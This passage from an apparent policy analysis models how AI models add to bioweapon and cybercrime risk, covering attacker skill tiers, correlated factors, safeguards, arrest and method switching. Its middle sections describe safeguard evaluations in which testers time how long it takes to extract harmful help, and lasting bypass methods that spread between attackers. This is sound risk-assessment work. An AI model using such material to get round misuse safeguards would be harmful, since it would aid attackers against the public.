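He also considers a scenario in which AI helps discover more dangerous viruses. The number of capable people stays at 981,000, but the chance that a release becomes an epidemic rises from 20% to 30%, and the average epidemic kills 10 million people instead of 2.5 million. His median estimate rises from 14,000 deaths a year to 52,000. A trial that counted how many novices completed a known task would not detect this increase, because the AI's help in this scenario changes what happens after someone succeeds.

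Righetti uses the same chance of an epidemic and the same death toll for all three groups, though his reviewers thought the chance would differ between them. If an attack by a biologist caused three times as many expected deaths as an attack by anyone else, biologists would account for 90% of the deaths at baseline and 45% with AI. Novices would still supply most of the successful attempts in the AI scenario, but the two groups would cause nearly equal harm. Safeguards designed only to stop novices would then leave much of the risk in place.

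Developers have found it difficult to rule out that their models would help stronger attackers. Zhang recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. This acknowledgement does not measure uplift, and there are too few such programmes to run the large trials that are possible with novices.

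### Weak and strong attackers in cybercrime

Murray and colleagues found that AI did not consistently help weak or strong attackers more across their nine cyber scenarios. For the best AI of 2025, the largest proportional increase in harm was in the scenario where one amateur commits invoice fraud by email. The simulated experts explained that AI was already good at writing personal messages and collecting information about targets. But neither the increase in harm nor the increase in success probability alone shrank steadily as attackers became more skilled.

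This is weak evidence that skill makes no difference. The scenarios differ in target and type of attack as well as in attacker, so comparing an amateur's fraud with a state's espionage does not isolate the effect of skill. Most of the numbers also came from simulated experts.

The paired scenarios are a fairer comparison because they keep the attacker's skill level the same and change the size of the victim. In the ransomware pair, AI increases the estimated number of groups attacking small companies but hardly changes the number attacking large ones. In the power network pair, AI draws more attackers to the large network, especially at the highest level of AI ability, but successful attacks increase less there than on the smaller network. These results do not clearly support the idea that AI lets the same attackers move on to bigger victims.

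*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* adds up cyber harm across five tiers of attackers, from unskilled criminals to states. Its example assumes public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview.

| Attackers | Baseline harm a year | Harm added by AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lowest tiers | $260bn | $49.65bn | 19% |
| Middle tier | $150bn | $18bn | 12% |
| Two highest tiers | $90bn | $0.25bn | 0.3% |

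About 73% of the added harm comes from the two lowest tiers, mainly through very many cheap attacks. However, the inputs were chosen to illustrate the method, and the baseline was set to add up to an outside estimate of $500bn. The paper describes the dominance of the lowest tiers as a modelling choice rather than a finding, so the example shows only that unskilled attackers could account for most of the harm without any of them causing a catastrophe.

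In the two highest tiers of the same example, the attempts that AI adds succeed less often than existing ones, because AI attracts less skilled people to difficult attacks and most of them fail. Suppose experienced attackers make 100 attempts a year and succeed in 20. AI then brings in newcomers who make 50 attempts and succeed in one. The number of successful attacks rises from 20 to 21, but the average success rate falls from 20% to 14%, so an analyst who looked only at the average would mistakenly conclude that AI had made attackers worse.

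### Describing attackers before a test

An analyst can include a test result in the sum only if they know which group of attackers it represents. Zhang's six attributes for describing attackers are technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time horizon. Righetti's education levels combine several of these, even though a good programmer may know no biology and a biologist may have no private laboratory. Time horizon is also separate from education, and the figures on persistence suggest that it can matter as much.

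Defining groups by every attribute would be unworkable, because six attributes with only three levels each give 729 combinations, and nobody could estimate the number of attackers in most of them. It is more practical to pick a few profiles that might contribute much of the harm and design tests around those. A trial might last a year for a patient novice and two weeks for an impulsive one, and the results would go into separate terms of the sum.

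Zhang argues that developers should write down such profiles before testing, as medical researchers specify their analysis before a trial. Otherwise, a developer that finds uplift among novices could decide afterwards that novices were never the concern. It could also test experts, find little improvement, and present the result as reassuring about attackers of every skill level.

The case for adding up over attackers of different skill is strongest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. If the developer of a hosted model discovers it has overlooked a group of attackers, it can change the safeguards or withdraw access. The developer of an open-weight model can do neither after release, and attackers can remove the model's built-in protections and share the altered copy. The analyst therefore has to include groups that could not remove those protections themselves but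 could use a copy someone more skilled has altered.

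## Correcting for factors that move together

A factor chain multiplies averages, and the product is usually wrong when the factors share a cause. Dividing attackers into groups corrects one case of this problem.

Suppose an attack has three steps. Half of attackers are strong, with a 90% chance of passing each step, and half are weak, with a 10% chance. The average chance of passing each step is 50%, so multiplying the averages gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%. But strong attackers pass all three steps 72.9% of the time and weak attackers 0.1% of the time, so the true success rate is 36.5%.

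Now suppose AI raises the weak attackers to 0.5 at every step and does nothing for the strong ones.

| | Simple product | True success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12.5% | 36.5% |
| With AI | 34.3% | 42.7% |
| Ratio | 2.7 | 1.2 |

Multiplying the average pass rates understates the attack's chance of success and greatly overstates the importance of AI. AI raises the average pass rate at each step from 0.5 to 0.7, and the multiplication applies that increase three times. But only weak attackers improve, and even with AI they complete the attack only one time in eight.

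Longer chains make the error worse. With ten steps, the simple product is 0.1% and the true rate is 17%. The same AI help multiplies the simple product by 29 but the true rate by only 1.003, because a weak attacker with AI completes all ten steps about once in 1,000 attempts.

### The error can run either way

For two factors, the average of the product exactly equals the product of the averages plus the covariance. Covariance is positive if the factors tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. For two of the steps above, the covariance is 0.16, so the true success rate is 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41, or 41%.

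Specialists can make the correlation between factors negative. Suppose half of attackers pass a laboratory step with a probability of 0.9 and a secrecy step with a probability of 0.1, while the other half have the reverse probabilities. The simple product of the average probabilities is 25%, but the true success rate is only 9%. If AI raises each attacker's weaker skill to 0.5, the simple product understates the effect, because it only about doubles, to 49%, while the true rate rises fivefold, to 45%.

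The direction of the error also depends on how the steps combine. If an attacker can try two routes and needs only one to work, the formula that Murray and colleagues use for independent routes gives a 75% chance of success when each route has a 50% chance. With the strong and weak attackers from the first example, the true figure is 59%, because most attackers who fail on one route are also bad at the other.

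The average pass rates of the steps therefore only loosely constrain the overall success rate. If three necessary steps each have a 50% pass rate, the overall success rate could be anywhere from 0%, if every attacker fails at least one step, to 50%, if the same half of attackers pass all three. The upper limit is a quick check on an estimate, since the overall success rate can't exceed the pass rate of the hardest necessary step.

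### What links the factors

Skill is the most obvious link between steps, but success at one step can also make the next one easier. Murray and colleagues give the example of an intruder spreading through a network, who may be able to reuse a method that has worked once. If the first move has a 50% chance of success and each of two later moves then has a 90% chance, the intruder completes all three 40.5% of the time. Treating the moves as three independent 50% chances would give only 12.5%. SaferAI therefore asks experts for one probability covering every use of a method in an attack.

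Willingness to try is linked to expected success. In Righetti's model, biologists are both the most likely to try and the most likely to succeed. SaferAI's definitions create a similar link in cybercrime. A group that fails completely at preparation makes fewer attempts, and one that prepares badly does worse at the later steps, so the same groups may have both a low attempt rate and a low success probability.

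The link between attempts and success can also be negative. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, describe an attacker who waits until the chance of success is high enough. Suppose this chance varies evenly between 0 and 100% from day to day. Someone who attacks whenever it is at least 50% will attack on half of all days and succeed in 75% of attacks, while someone who waits for at least 90% will attack on one day in ten and succeed in 95% of attacks. An analyst who combined the first attacker's attempt rate with the second's success rate would get an estimate that fits neither attacker.

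AI capability can affect every factor at once. Suppose there is a 50% chance that attackers get a model that doubles the number of actors, the attempt rate and the success probability, and a 50% chance that nothing changes. Each factor's average multiplier is 1.5, and multiplying the three averages gives about 3.4. But the average combined multiplier is actually (8 + 1) / 2 = 4.5. Righetti accounts for this with scenarios in which AI crosses several capability thresholds together. Many experts he interviewed thought that no single technical obstacle blocks every attack, and he notes that removing more than one can have a multiplicative effect.

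Attacker strength may also be linked to the harm each success causes, in which case an average taken from past losses can match the baseline but give the wrong uplift. In the earlier example, 10 skilled groups had 8.2 successes a year between them and 90 amateur groups had 1.8. If a skilled group's success costs $3m and an amateur's costs $100,000, baseline harm is $24.8m, or about $2.5m per success. Multiplying the 10 successes by that average gives the right baseline. But if AI raises the amateurs to 9 successes, the same average predicts a 72% rise in harm, when the true rise is 3%.

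### Asking about the attackers who remain

One remedy is to use conditional probabilities, meaning probabilities that apply once something else has happened. For three necessary steps, the exact formula is:

P(success) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2)

The vertical bar means "given". In the three-step example, 90% of the attackers who pass step 1 are strong, so attackers who reach step 2 have an 82% chance of passing it. Those who reach step 3 have an 89% chance of passing it. The product, 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89, is the correct 36.5%.

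This takes three numbers, the same as the simple product, but the questions are harder because an expert has to imagine the attackers who have reached each step instead of typical ones. The analyst also has to ask again for the world with AI, where the probabilities are 70%, 75.7% and 80.6%. The last two are lower than at baseline, even though AI made no attacker worse at those steps, because more weak attackers now reach them. An analyst who updated only step 1 would get 51% instead of 42.7%.

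Righetti makes this kind of adjustment in his model. He uses a higher chance of operational success for people who pass the laboratory stage, because someone who could make a virus in a laboratory is probably more capable than most people with the same education. He leaves that chance unchanged when people have AI, because less exceptional people then pass the laboratory stage. The falling probabilities in the example support this reasoning, but the effect may not exactly offset AI's help with planning.

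SaferAI asks experts to condition each step only on the previous one. This shortcut can understate the overall probability even when every step is necessary. Murray and colleagues argue that the result is the same, because failing any step means failing the attack. But in the three-step example, where every step is necessary, attackers who pass step 2 have an 82% chance of passing step 3, while those who pass both earlier steps have an 89% chance. The shortcut gives 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.82 = 33.6%, which is much closer to the true probability than 12.5%. With ten steps, however, it gives 8.4%, about half the true 17%.

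The shortcut is exact if success at a step implies success at all earlier ones. For instance, if an intruder can copy files only after getting in and finding them, then anyone who has copied the files has also completed the first two steps. The shortcut is also exact if the earlier steps provide no further information once the result of the previous step is known, but this is normally false because the same skill affects several steps. Murray and colleagues say that their order of steps need not match the order of events, and that attackers may use the same tactic several times, so neither condition is safe to assume.

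The error may be small in practice, since an expert asked about a late step may imagine an intruder who has passed the earlier ones. SaferAI could remove the doubt, without collecting any more estimates, by asking experts for the probability of each step "given success at all earlier steps".

### Putting the shared cause into the model

The analyst can instead model the cause directly. In the three-step example, splitting attackers into strong and weak does this and gives the right answer both with and without AI. This approach requires a full set of estimates for each group, and it doesn't account for differences within each group.

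If nobody can identify the groups, the analyst can treat skill as a hidden variable with an assumed spread. Suppose an attacker has the same chance q of passing each step, and q is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across attackers. The average chance per step is 50%, but the overall success rate for three steps is the average of q³, which is 25%, compared with 12.5% if all attackers were identical and 36.5% with the two extreme groups. An analyst who doesn't know the spread can report all three rates, which is more honest than giving only the lowest.

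A Bayesian network extends this idea to many factors. It is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, plus the probabilities of each factor for every combination of its direct causes. Fully describing how ten pass-or-fail steps depend on one another takes 1,023 numbers. If two levels of skill explain all the dependence, 21 are enough: the share of strong attackers and, for each step, the pass rate at each skill level. The network can also be used to infer causes from effects. In the three-step example, a defender who sees that an intruder has passed step 1 can raise their estimate of the probability that the intruder is strong from 50% to 90%.

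In SaferAI's network, the benchmark score is the shared cause. The analyst sets the AI's ability first and then draws every factor at that level, which captures how a better model tends to raise several factors together. Drawing all the factors from one expert at a time, as SaferAI does, also helps. If one expert put all three steps at 0.9 and another put them all at 0.1, this method would give an average of 36.5%, while averaging their answers before multiplying would give 12.5%.

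However, a benchmark score measures the AI, not the person using it. The strong and weak attackers in the example could all have the same model, so fixing its score would not remove the error. Murray and colleagues reasonably say that conditioning on the benchmark "helps capture" dependence between steps, but they also call the network somewhat underparameterised. The network can give the probability that a whole attack succeeds, but not the probability of success at one step given success at any other.

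Adding three levels of attacker skill to the network would raise the estimates needed from each expert for the ransomware scenario from 50 to 150. SaferAI rejected detailed maps of attack routes partly because their many conditional dependencies could lead to overfitting, where a model reproduces chance patterns in its data. The better compromise is probably to add skill only for the few steps where strong and weak attackers differ most.

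### Cox's criticism of the product formula

Terrorism analysts debated this problem before AI misuse became a concern. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, examined methods for deciding which American infrastructure to protect first. He objected that the formula doesn't adjust for correlations among its factors, that the resulting risks don't add up properly across targets, and that analysts can't use the scores to find the best way to divide a defence budget. He also considered the three numbers subjective and ambiguous, especially when analysts assign probabilities to the actions of opponents who adapt.

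In their 2011 paper, Brown and Cox give an invented record of two types of attack that shows how badly correlation can mislead:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Strong attackers | 500 successes in 1,000 (50%) | 10 in 11 (91%) |
| Weak attackers | 5 in 100 (5%) | 100 in 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 in 1,100 (46%) | 110 in 1,011 (11%) |

Strong and weak attackers both do better with B than with A. A looks about four times as likely to succeed overall only because strong attackers nearly always chose it. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

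A defender who knew only the bottom row would strengthen defences against A, and might push attackers towards the method that works better for all of them. The bottom row is just as misleading for estimating uplift. If AI led 1,000 more weak attackers to try A, using the overall success rate would give an estimate of 459 extra successes, while using the weak attackers' own rate would give 50. The second estimate would be too low if AI also improved their success rate.

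One defender of the formula complained that such toy examples don't show that the critics' alternatives would work on real problems. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that one small counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They are right about that, but a counterexample with invented numbers doesn't show how often real correlations are strong enough to reverse a decision. Their conclusion that competent analysts should abandon the formula needs evidence of how often that happens.

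The National Research Council took a more moderate view. It accepted that analysts could in principle estimate conditional distributions that capture the dependence between factors, and still multiply them. But it thought a product could not represent feedback so simply, because a choice that affects one factor then changes the others.

By that standard, the AI models escape part of the criticism:

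| Dependence | Righetti | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|
| Skill across steps | Three groups, with operational success estimated for those who pass the laboratory stage | One level of attacker per scenario, with each step conditioned on the previous one |
| Expected success and willingness to try | A separate attempt rate for each group | Only as far as experts allow for it in their estimates |
| AI capability across factors | Scenarios that change several factors together | A shared benchmark score |
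| Attacker strength and harm | Missing, since all groups cause the same harm per epidemic | Separate scenarios, but no link within a scenario |

Righetti's model accounts better for differences between attackers, while SaferAI's accounts better for differences between AI systems. The five-tier example in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* also separates attackers by strength. The toy case, which assumes 100 identical groups, does not address Cox's objection. None of these models fully accounts for opponents who adapt.

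### Signs of missed dependence

If experts give the same written reason for low numbers at several steps, such as "most criminals lack the skill", those steps share a cause. Another test is to split the attackers roughly in two and recalculate the total. If it changes a lot, the original estimate averaged over differences between attackers that affect the result.

When the same people attempt several tasks in a trial, researchers can check for dependence more directly by multiplying the completion rates for each task and comparing the result with the share of people who completed them all. If 30% complete each of three tasks and success on each is independent, 2.7% would be expected to complete all three. A result of 15% would be strong evidence of dependence, provided the trial was large enough.

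Dependence between attacks, rather than between steps, can go unnoticed because it doesn't always change expected harm. In the toy case, 200 attempts with a 5% chance each give an average of 10 successes a year. If the attempts are independent, the chance of 30 or more successes in a year is below one in a million. But if a widespread software flaw raises the success rate to 23% in one year out of ten, and the rate is 3% in the others, the average is still 10 successes a year, but about one year in ten will have 30 or more. *Limits of Risk Predictability in a Cascading Alternating Renewal Process Model* states more generally that most quantitative risk models underestimate worst cases because they assume independent events.

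Long chains deserve particular suspicion because multiplying many moderate numbers can produce almost any degree of reassurance or doubt. Murray and colleagues mention the same difficulty with safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe. If a case depends on ten claims, each with 95% confidence, multiplying gives only about 60%. But if the doubt about all ten comes from a single source, such as whether the tests were reliable, confidence in the whole case could be close to 95%.

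When an analyst wrongly treats the steps of an attack as independent, the estimated probability of success is usually far lower than the historical rate. For example, ten independent steps with a 50% chance each imply about two successes in 2,000 attempts. If records show 100, the estimate is wrong, but the error may be in the step probabilities rather than the assumption of independence. Ten independent steps with a 74% chance each would also produce about 100 successes. To find out which is wrong, the analyst needs evidence on whether attackers who pass the early steps do unusually well at the later ones.

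The historical record is much less helpful for epidemics. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk. If the yearly probability of a deliberate epidemic were 10%, the chance of going fifty years without one would be only 0.5%. That chance would be 61% if the yearly probability were 1%, and almost 100% if it were one in a million. The record can therefore reveal that a chain's estimate is far too high, but not that multiplying the factors has made it far too low.

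## Adding terms for safeguards, screening and arrest

In the chains so far, every attacker who uses AI gets its full help. In practice, developers' safeguards block some of that help. Outside the AI model, suppliers check who is buying dangerous materials, and police arrest plotters. Both are forms of interdiction.

These barriers belong in different places in the chain. A safeguard can remove only the harm that AI adds, because an attacker whom the model refuses can still attack without it. Interdiction can stop any attack, whether or not the attacker used AI. The formula for both is:

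H = k × [H₀ + g × (H₁ − H₀)]

As before, H₀ is expected harm without the AI and H₁ is expected harm when attackers have full access to it. The access term, g, is the share of the AI's added harm that remains despite the safeguards, and k is the share of all harm that remains despite interdiction.

In the toy case, H₀ is $10m a year and H₁ is $31.7m. Safeguards that cut access to 10% would lower expected harm to $10m + (0.1 × $21.7m) = $12.2m. If a new police unit also stopped half of all attacks, expected harm would fall to $6.1m. An analyst who multiplied the whole chain by the access term would estimate expected harm at $3.2m with the safeguards alone. That is below the $10m baseline because the calculation wrongly assumes that the safeguards also stop criminals who never used AI.

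The formula assumes that each attacker gets either all of the model's help or none. If every attacker instead got a tenth of the increase in each factor, the safeguards would lower the total to $11.5m instead of $12.2m.

### Estimates that already include a barrier

Before adding either term, an analyst has to check whether the other numbers already include it.

| Evidence | Model safeguards | Arrest and screening |
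|---|---|---|
| Active Site's laboratory trial | Left out, since participants used models without the usual filters | Left out |
| Righetti's operational success (O) | Left out | Included |
| SaferAI's baseline figures for ransomware | Do not apply, since the baseline has no AI | Included, since the attacks took place in a world with police |
| Records of attacks since criminals adopted AI | Included | Included |

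Righetti labels his estimates "pre-mitigation", so it is valid to multiply his uplift by an access term. But multiplying his total by a chance of escaping arrest would count arrest twice, because O is already the share of capable people who aren't stopped.

SaferAI's estimates of harm with AI also include some interdiction. Murray and colleagues found that the attempt rate was not the largest contributor to the change in harm in any of the nine scenarios. The rationale from their simulated experts was that more attempts would raise the risk of police detection.

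If the baseline already includes some interdiction, k should cover only the change. Suppose police now stop 20% of attacks and a new programme would raise this to 40%. The share that gets through falls from 80% to 60%, so k is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. Using 0.6 would count the existing police work twice.

Some measures are both safeguard and interdiction. For example, a developer may ban a user and report them to the police. The analyst can count the ban in g and the arrest in k, as long as no stopped attacker is counted in both. An arrest that depends on such a report can't reduce the baseline, because the developer can't report attackers who never use its model.

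### How much access attackers have

SaferAI omits the access term and assumes that attackers can use everything a model can do, either by getting around its safeguards or by using a modified open-weight model. Murray and colleagues justify this with a 2025 report by Anthropic, which indicated that even leading models remained vulnerable to attempts to get around their safeguards. They conclude that determined attackers can get most of what they want, but expect the term to matter more as safeguards improve.

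SaferAI does not estimate how much its assumption of full access changes its totals. Including g leaves the baselines the same but multiplies each increase by g. In SaferAI's ransomware scenario, 10 groups make 2,000 attempts a year at baseline, and 18 groups make 4,500 with AI that solves the whole benchmark. The total with AI would fall to 3,250 attempts if g were 0.5, and to 2,250 if g were 0.1. SaferAI's estimates of uplift are therefore too high to the extent that safeguards work. The assumption of full access is more convincing for a state's hackers than for an amateur with a few days and $1,000.

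*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* includes an access term, which depends on how the developer releases the model and on the attacker's strength. The paper sets ordinary public access to 1 and measures other levels of access relative to it.

| Release | Access, weakest attackers | Access, strongest attackers | Harm added by AI a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | 2 | $135.8bn |
| Public access | 1 | 1 | $67.9bn |
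| Public access with safety filters | 0.60 | 0.45 | $39.3bn |
| Vetted users only | 0.001 | 0.09 | $0.32bn |

Open weights score 2 because people can copy the model, retrain it and build it into automated tools. If the scores are rescaled so that 1 means unrestricted use, public access becomes 0.5 and filtered access about 0.2 to 0.3. For open-weight models, g is then close to 1, since attackers can remove the built-in protections and the developer can't ban anyone.

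Vetting works less well against the strongest attackers because a state can pose as a legitimate customer. As a result, the two lowest tiers' share of the added harm falls from 73% with public access to about 45% with vetted access.

The access values are guesses, and the paper presents them as targets for auditors to check. Its more useful result is that safeguards would have to cut access to about 1.5% of the public level to keep the added harm below $1bn a year, a reference figure taken from California law. A developer claiming to have done this would need evidence such as how often banned users return and how often unsuitable customers pass its checks.

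### From effort to access

Testers cannot observe g directly, but they can measure how long it takes to get harmful help from a protected model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* introduces a method for turning these measurements into a risk estimate. The full version, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), describes how a hypothetical developer could argue that its safeguards keep risk below a chosen limit.

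First, experts on the threat write a set of requests that represent the help an attacker would need. Skilled testers then try to get useful answers from the protected model. The developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model) and records how much time the testers spent. This gives a curve for each tester that relates time spent to requests fulfilled.

Bans would interrupt the testing, so the developer measures the delay they cause separately. When testers do something that would have led to a ban, they keep their account, but the developer adds to their recorded time. A second team measures how long it takes to get back in after a ban, which determines how much time to add. The developer then combines the curves and extends them to estimate the effort a real attacker would need.

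An "uplift model" converts the effort into risk:

Risk = attempts per year × harm per success × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t on the attack, and f(t) describes how attackers differ in the time they are willing to spend. The integral is the average chance of success, so the formula is the usual chain with N and a combined. Clymer and colleagues calculate the risk without the model and with the protected model, and the difference is the uplift. (Their printed formula for the risk without the model contains the success curve for the unprotected model, evidently by mistake.)

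Safeguards enter through p(t). If an attacker needs three months to make some amount of progress with an unprotected model, and another two to get around the safeguards, the same progress takes five months, and some attackers give up before then.

In an invented example, anyone who completes a project has a 10% chance of success. The project takes a year without AI and three months with an unprotected model, and safeguards add three months. Righetti's estimates of how long attackers persevere, which start from people who put in at least a month, give the following results:

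| | Time needed | Attackers who last that long | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 12 months | 8% | 0.8% |
| Unprotected model | 3 months | 32% | 3.2% |
| Protected model | 6 months | 16% | 1.6% |

The unprotected model adds 2.4 percentage points and the protected one adds 0.8, so g is one-third. The safeguards in this example removed two-thirds of the uplift without permanently blocking anyone. They made half of the attackers who would otherwise have finished give up.

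If the safeguards added nine months, the project would take a year again and the uplift would be zero. If they added more, the formula would give a risk below the baseline. This could happen if attackers wasted months on a model that never helped them, but they could also abandon it and work without AI. Without evidence that they would persist with the model, the analyst should set the uplift to zero.

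Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They assume, for example, that an AI model affects risk only by changing how long an attack takes, and that the number of attempts is fixed. They acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false but argue that a developer can choose values that overstate the risk, for instance by hiring testers more skilled than the novices in the scenario. But a developer that overstates every risk will restrict harmless uses and may stop taking its own warnings seriously.

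### When one defeat lasts

Treating every request as a separate test can easily lead to overestimating safeguards. Suppose an attack needs 20 pieces of help and the model refuses nine harmful requests in ten. If each refusal were independent and the attacker could ask only once for each piece, almost nobody would get all 20. But if one attacker in ten finds a way past the safeguards that keeps working, those attackers can get all 20.

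A lasting method can also spread to other attackers. In the toy case, suppose g is normally 0.01, but in one year in ten somebody publishes a method that gives everyone full access for the whole year. The average g is then 0.109, almost eleven times the normal value, and the average uplift is $2.4m a year instead of $0.2m. A test in an ordinary year would miss nearly all of this risk.

The uplift then depends heavily on how quickly the developer responds. If the developer restored the safeguards after a month, the average g would fall to about 0.018 and the uplift to $0.4m, even if attackers could use their month of access immediately.

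Clymer and colleagues include continued testing after release, and a commitment to correct the problem within a month if the estimated risk is heading above the limit. When they simulated a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards, risk did not jump at once, because attackers still needed time to finish their projects. With the example settings, risk took three months to cross the limit, so a one-month response would be fast enough.

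Both figures are illustrative, and the one month is arbitrary. The argument also depends on attacks being slow. Clymer and colleagues define an attempt as more than two weeks of work by a novice with less than $30,000, and acknowledge that their approach may not work for harms that take only a few requests or a few days. The approach also doesn't work for open-weight models, because the developer can't fix them after release.

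Success against one barrier can also be correlated with success against a different one. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) favoured layers of defence, including safeguards on AI models and screening by companies that make synthetic DNA. If the same capable 10% of attackers defeat both layers, the second layer stops no additional attackers.

### Arrest and repeated attempts

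An attacker who fails may try again, unless the police intervene. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, and each failure leads to arrest with probability c. An attacker who is still free after a failure starts again with the same chances. The probability of eventual success, P, is therefore:

P = s + (1 − s)(1 − c)P

Solving for P gives:

P = s / (s + (1 − s)c)

An attacker who succeeds in 5% of attempts and has a 10% chance of arrest after each failure has a 34% chance of eventually succeeding. If AI doubles the success rate per attempt to 10%, the chance of eventual success rises to 53%. That is only about 1.5 times as high, because some of the attackers whom AI helps to succeed would have succeeded on a later attempt anyway.

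| Chance of arrest after a failure | Eventual success when s = 5% | Eventual success when s = 10% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 10% | 2.0 |
| 50% | 10% | 18% | 1.9 |
| 10% | 34% | 53% | 1.5 |
| 1% | 84% | 92% | 1.1 |

The correction changes the number of attempts in the chain. When s is 5%, an attacker makes an average of 6.9 attempts before succeeding or going to prison. When s is 10%, the average is 5.3. An analyst who doubled the success probability but left the number of attempts at 6.9 would predict a 69% chance of eventual success instead of 53%.

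This applies to attackers who want to succeed once. A ransomware group keeps going after a success, so under the same rule it can expect ten failures before an arrest. When s doubles, the average number of successes in that time rises from 0.53 to 1.11, a factor of 2.1. In this case, uplift per attempt slightly understates uplift per attacker.

By the same formula, policing would have to raise the chance of arrest after a failure from 10% to 21% to offset the AI and bring the chance of eventual success back from 53% to 34%. If AI also helped attackers avoid the police and halved the chance of arrest to 5%, the chance of eventual success would be 69%, twice the original figure.

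Few real attackers try indefinitely. Anything else that ends the attempts, such as boredom or lack of money, has the same effect as arrest, so c should include it. If 10% of failures lead to arrest and 40% of the attackers still free then give up, c is 46%. Doubling s then raises eventual success from 10% to 19%, so the ratio is back to 1.9. The simple chain therefore fits novices who usually give up early better than it fits determined attackers.

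Repeated attempts also raise the overall chance of success less if some attackers can never succeed. An average s of 5% could describe a group in which half the attackers have a 10% chance of success per attempt and the other half have none. With a 10% chance of arrest after each failed attempt, 26% of this group would eventually succeed, compared with 34% if everyone had the same 5% chance per attempt.

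A good value for c is hard to find. Plots often become public because the police made an arrest, so public records probably make arrest look more likely than it is.

### People who never try

Barriers can also deter people from starting. Suppose 100 attackers use AI that gives them a 10% chance of success per attempt, and each keeps trying until he or she succeeds or is arrested. If the police raise the chance of arrest after a failure from 10% to 20%, the number who eventually succeed falls from 53 to 36. If the higher risk also persuades a quarter of them not to try, it falls to 27. An analyst who ignored deterrence would count 17 prevented successes instead of 26.

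Clymer and colleagues' model can't capture deterrence by safeguards because it fixes the number of attempts. It includes people who give up partway through, but not those who never start because they expect the AI to refuse or report them. Some of the people deterred might choose another method, so part of the harm might still occur.

The attempt rate may already reflect some deterrence. Righetti bases his rates partly on past crimes, whose perpetrators knew they might go to prison. As with arrest, an analyst should add only the deterrent effect of a new measure.

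### What experts expect from safeguards and screening

The best available estimates of how much such measures would reduce biological risk come from a survey. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

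| Situation | Median expert's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a virus | 1.25% |
| The same AI, with both model safeguards and DNA-synthesis screening | 0.4% |

In the last row, developers must keep the most capable models' weights private and protect the models against misuse, and major economies require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check customers and orders. Together, the two measures remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI adds, or about 90%. For an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people, that would prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year.

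The combined figure does not show how much each measure contributes. The formula at the start of this section gives 0.4% = k × (0.3% + g × 0.95%), which many pairs of k and g satisfy. If screening did nothing, safeguards would have to remove about 90% of the AI's added risk. If screening stopped half of all attacks, safeguards would have to remove only 47%. If it stopped 68%, the risk would fall to 0.4% without any safeguards.

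The distinction matters if a similar model becomes available to download, because safeguards would then do little, but screening would still work against attackers whether or not they use AI. The risk would return to nearly 1.25% under the first combination but rise only to about 0.6% under the second.

These are judgements about hypothetical AI, and experts have misjudged AI progress in both directions. Most expected that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The median expert had said this ability would raise the yearly risk to 1.5%.

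However, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that AI helped less in Active Site's trial than most forecasters expected. The novices' 5% success rate is also far below what it would be if half of non-experts could make a virus. The 2025 survey's estimate of a 90% reduction is therefore more useful than its 1.25% figure, though it also depends on both measures working about as well as the experts imagined.

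## Allowing for attackers who switch methods

Some attackers who take up a method would otherwise have used another, and the harm they would have caused with it no longer occurs. A chain for one method of attack leaves this out, because it counts every attempt as additional. Criminologists call a change of method, target or tool "displacement".

Suppose an attacker makes one attempt a year and wants to maximize expected harm. Method X has a 50% chance of success and does 10 units of harm if it succeeds, so its expected harm is 5 units. Method Y does 100 units if it succeeds but has only a 2% chance, so its expected harm is 2 units, and he picks X. If an AI model then raises Y's chance of success to 10%, Y's expected harm rises to 10 units and he switches to Y.

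| | Chain for X | Chain for Y | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| With AI | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Change | −5 | +10 | +5 |

If the developer blocks the model's help with Y, the attacker goes back to X. The safeguard then reduces expected harm by 5, half the reduction estimated from the chain for Y. The reduction is smaller if the model also helps with a third method, Z. If the expected harm from Z is 9 with AI and the developer blocks only the help with Y, the attacker moves to Z and the safeguard reduces expected harm by 1.

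### Replacing the attempt rate with a choice

To allow for switching, an analyst can keep the total number of attempts and divide it among the methods:

H = N × a × Σ (s × p × h)

Here s is the share of attempts that use a method, and the sum runs over all the methods. AI can change the shares as well as the success probabilities.

In the example, the share using Y jumps from 0 to 100% once Y's chance of success passes 5%. Real attackers differ from one another and make mistakes, so a gradual change is more realistic. A common formula for two methods is:

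Share using Y = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(V_Y − V_X)))

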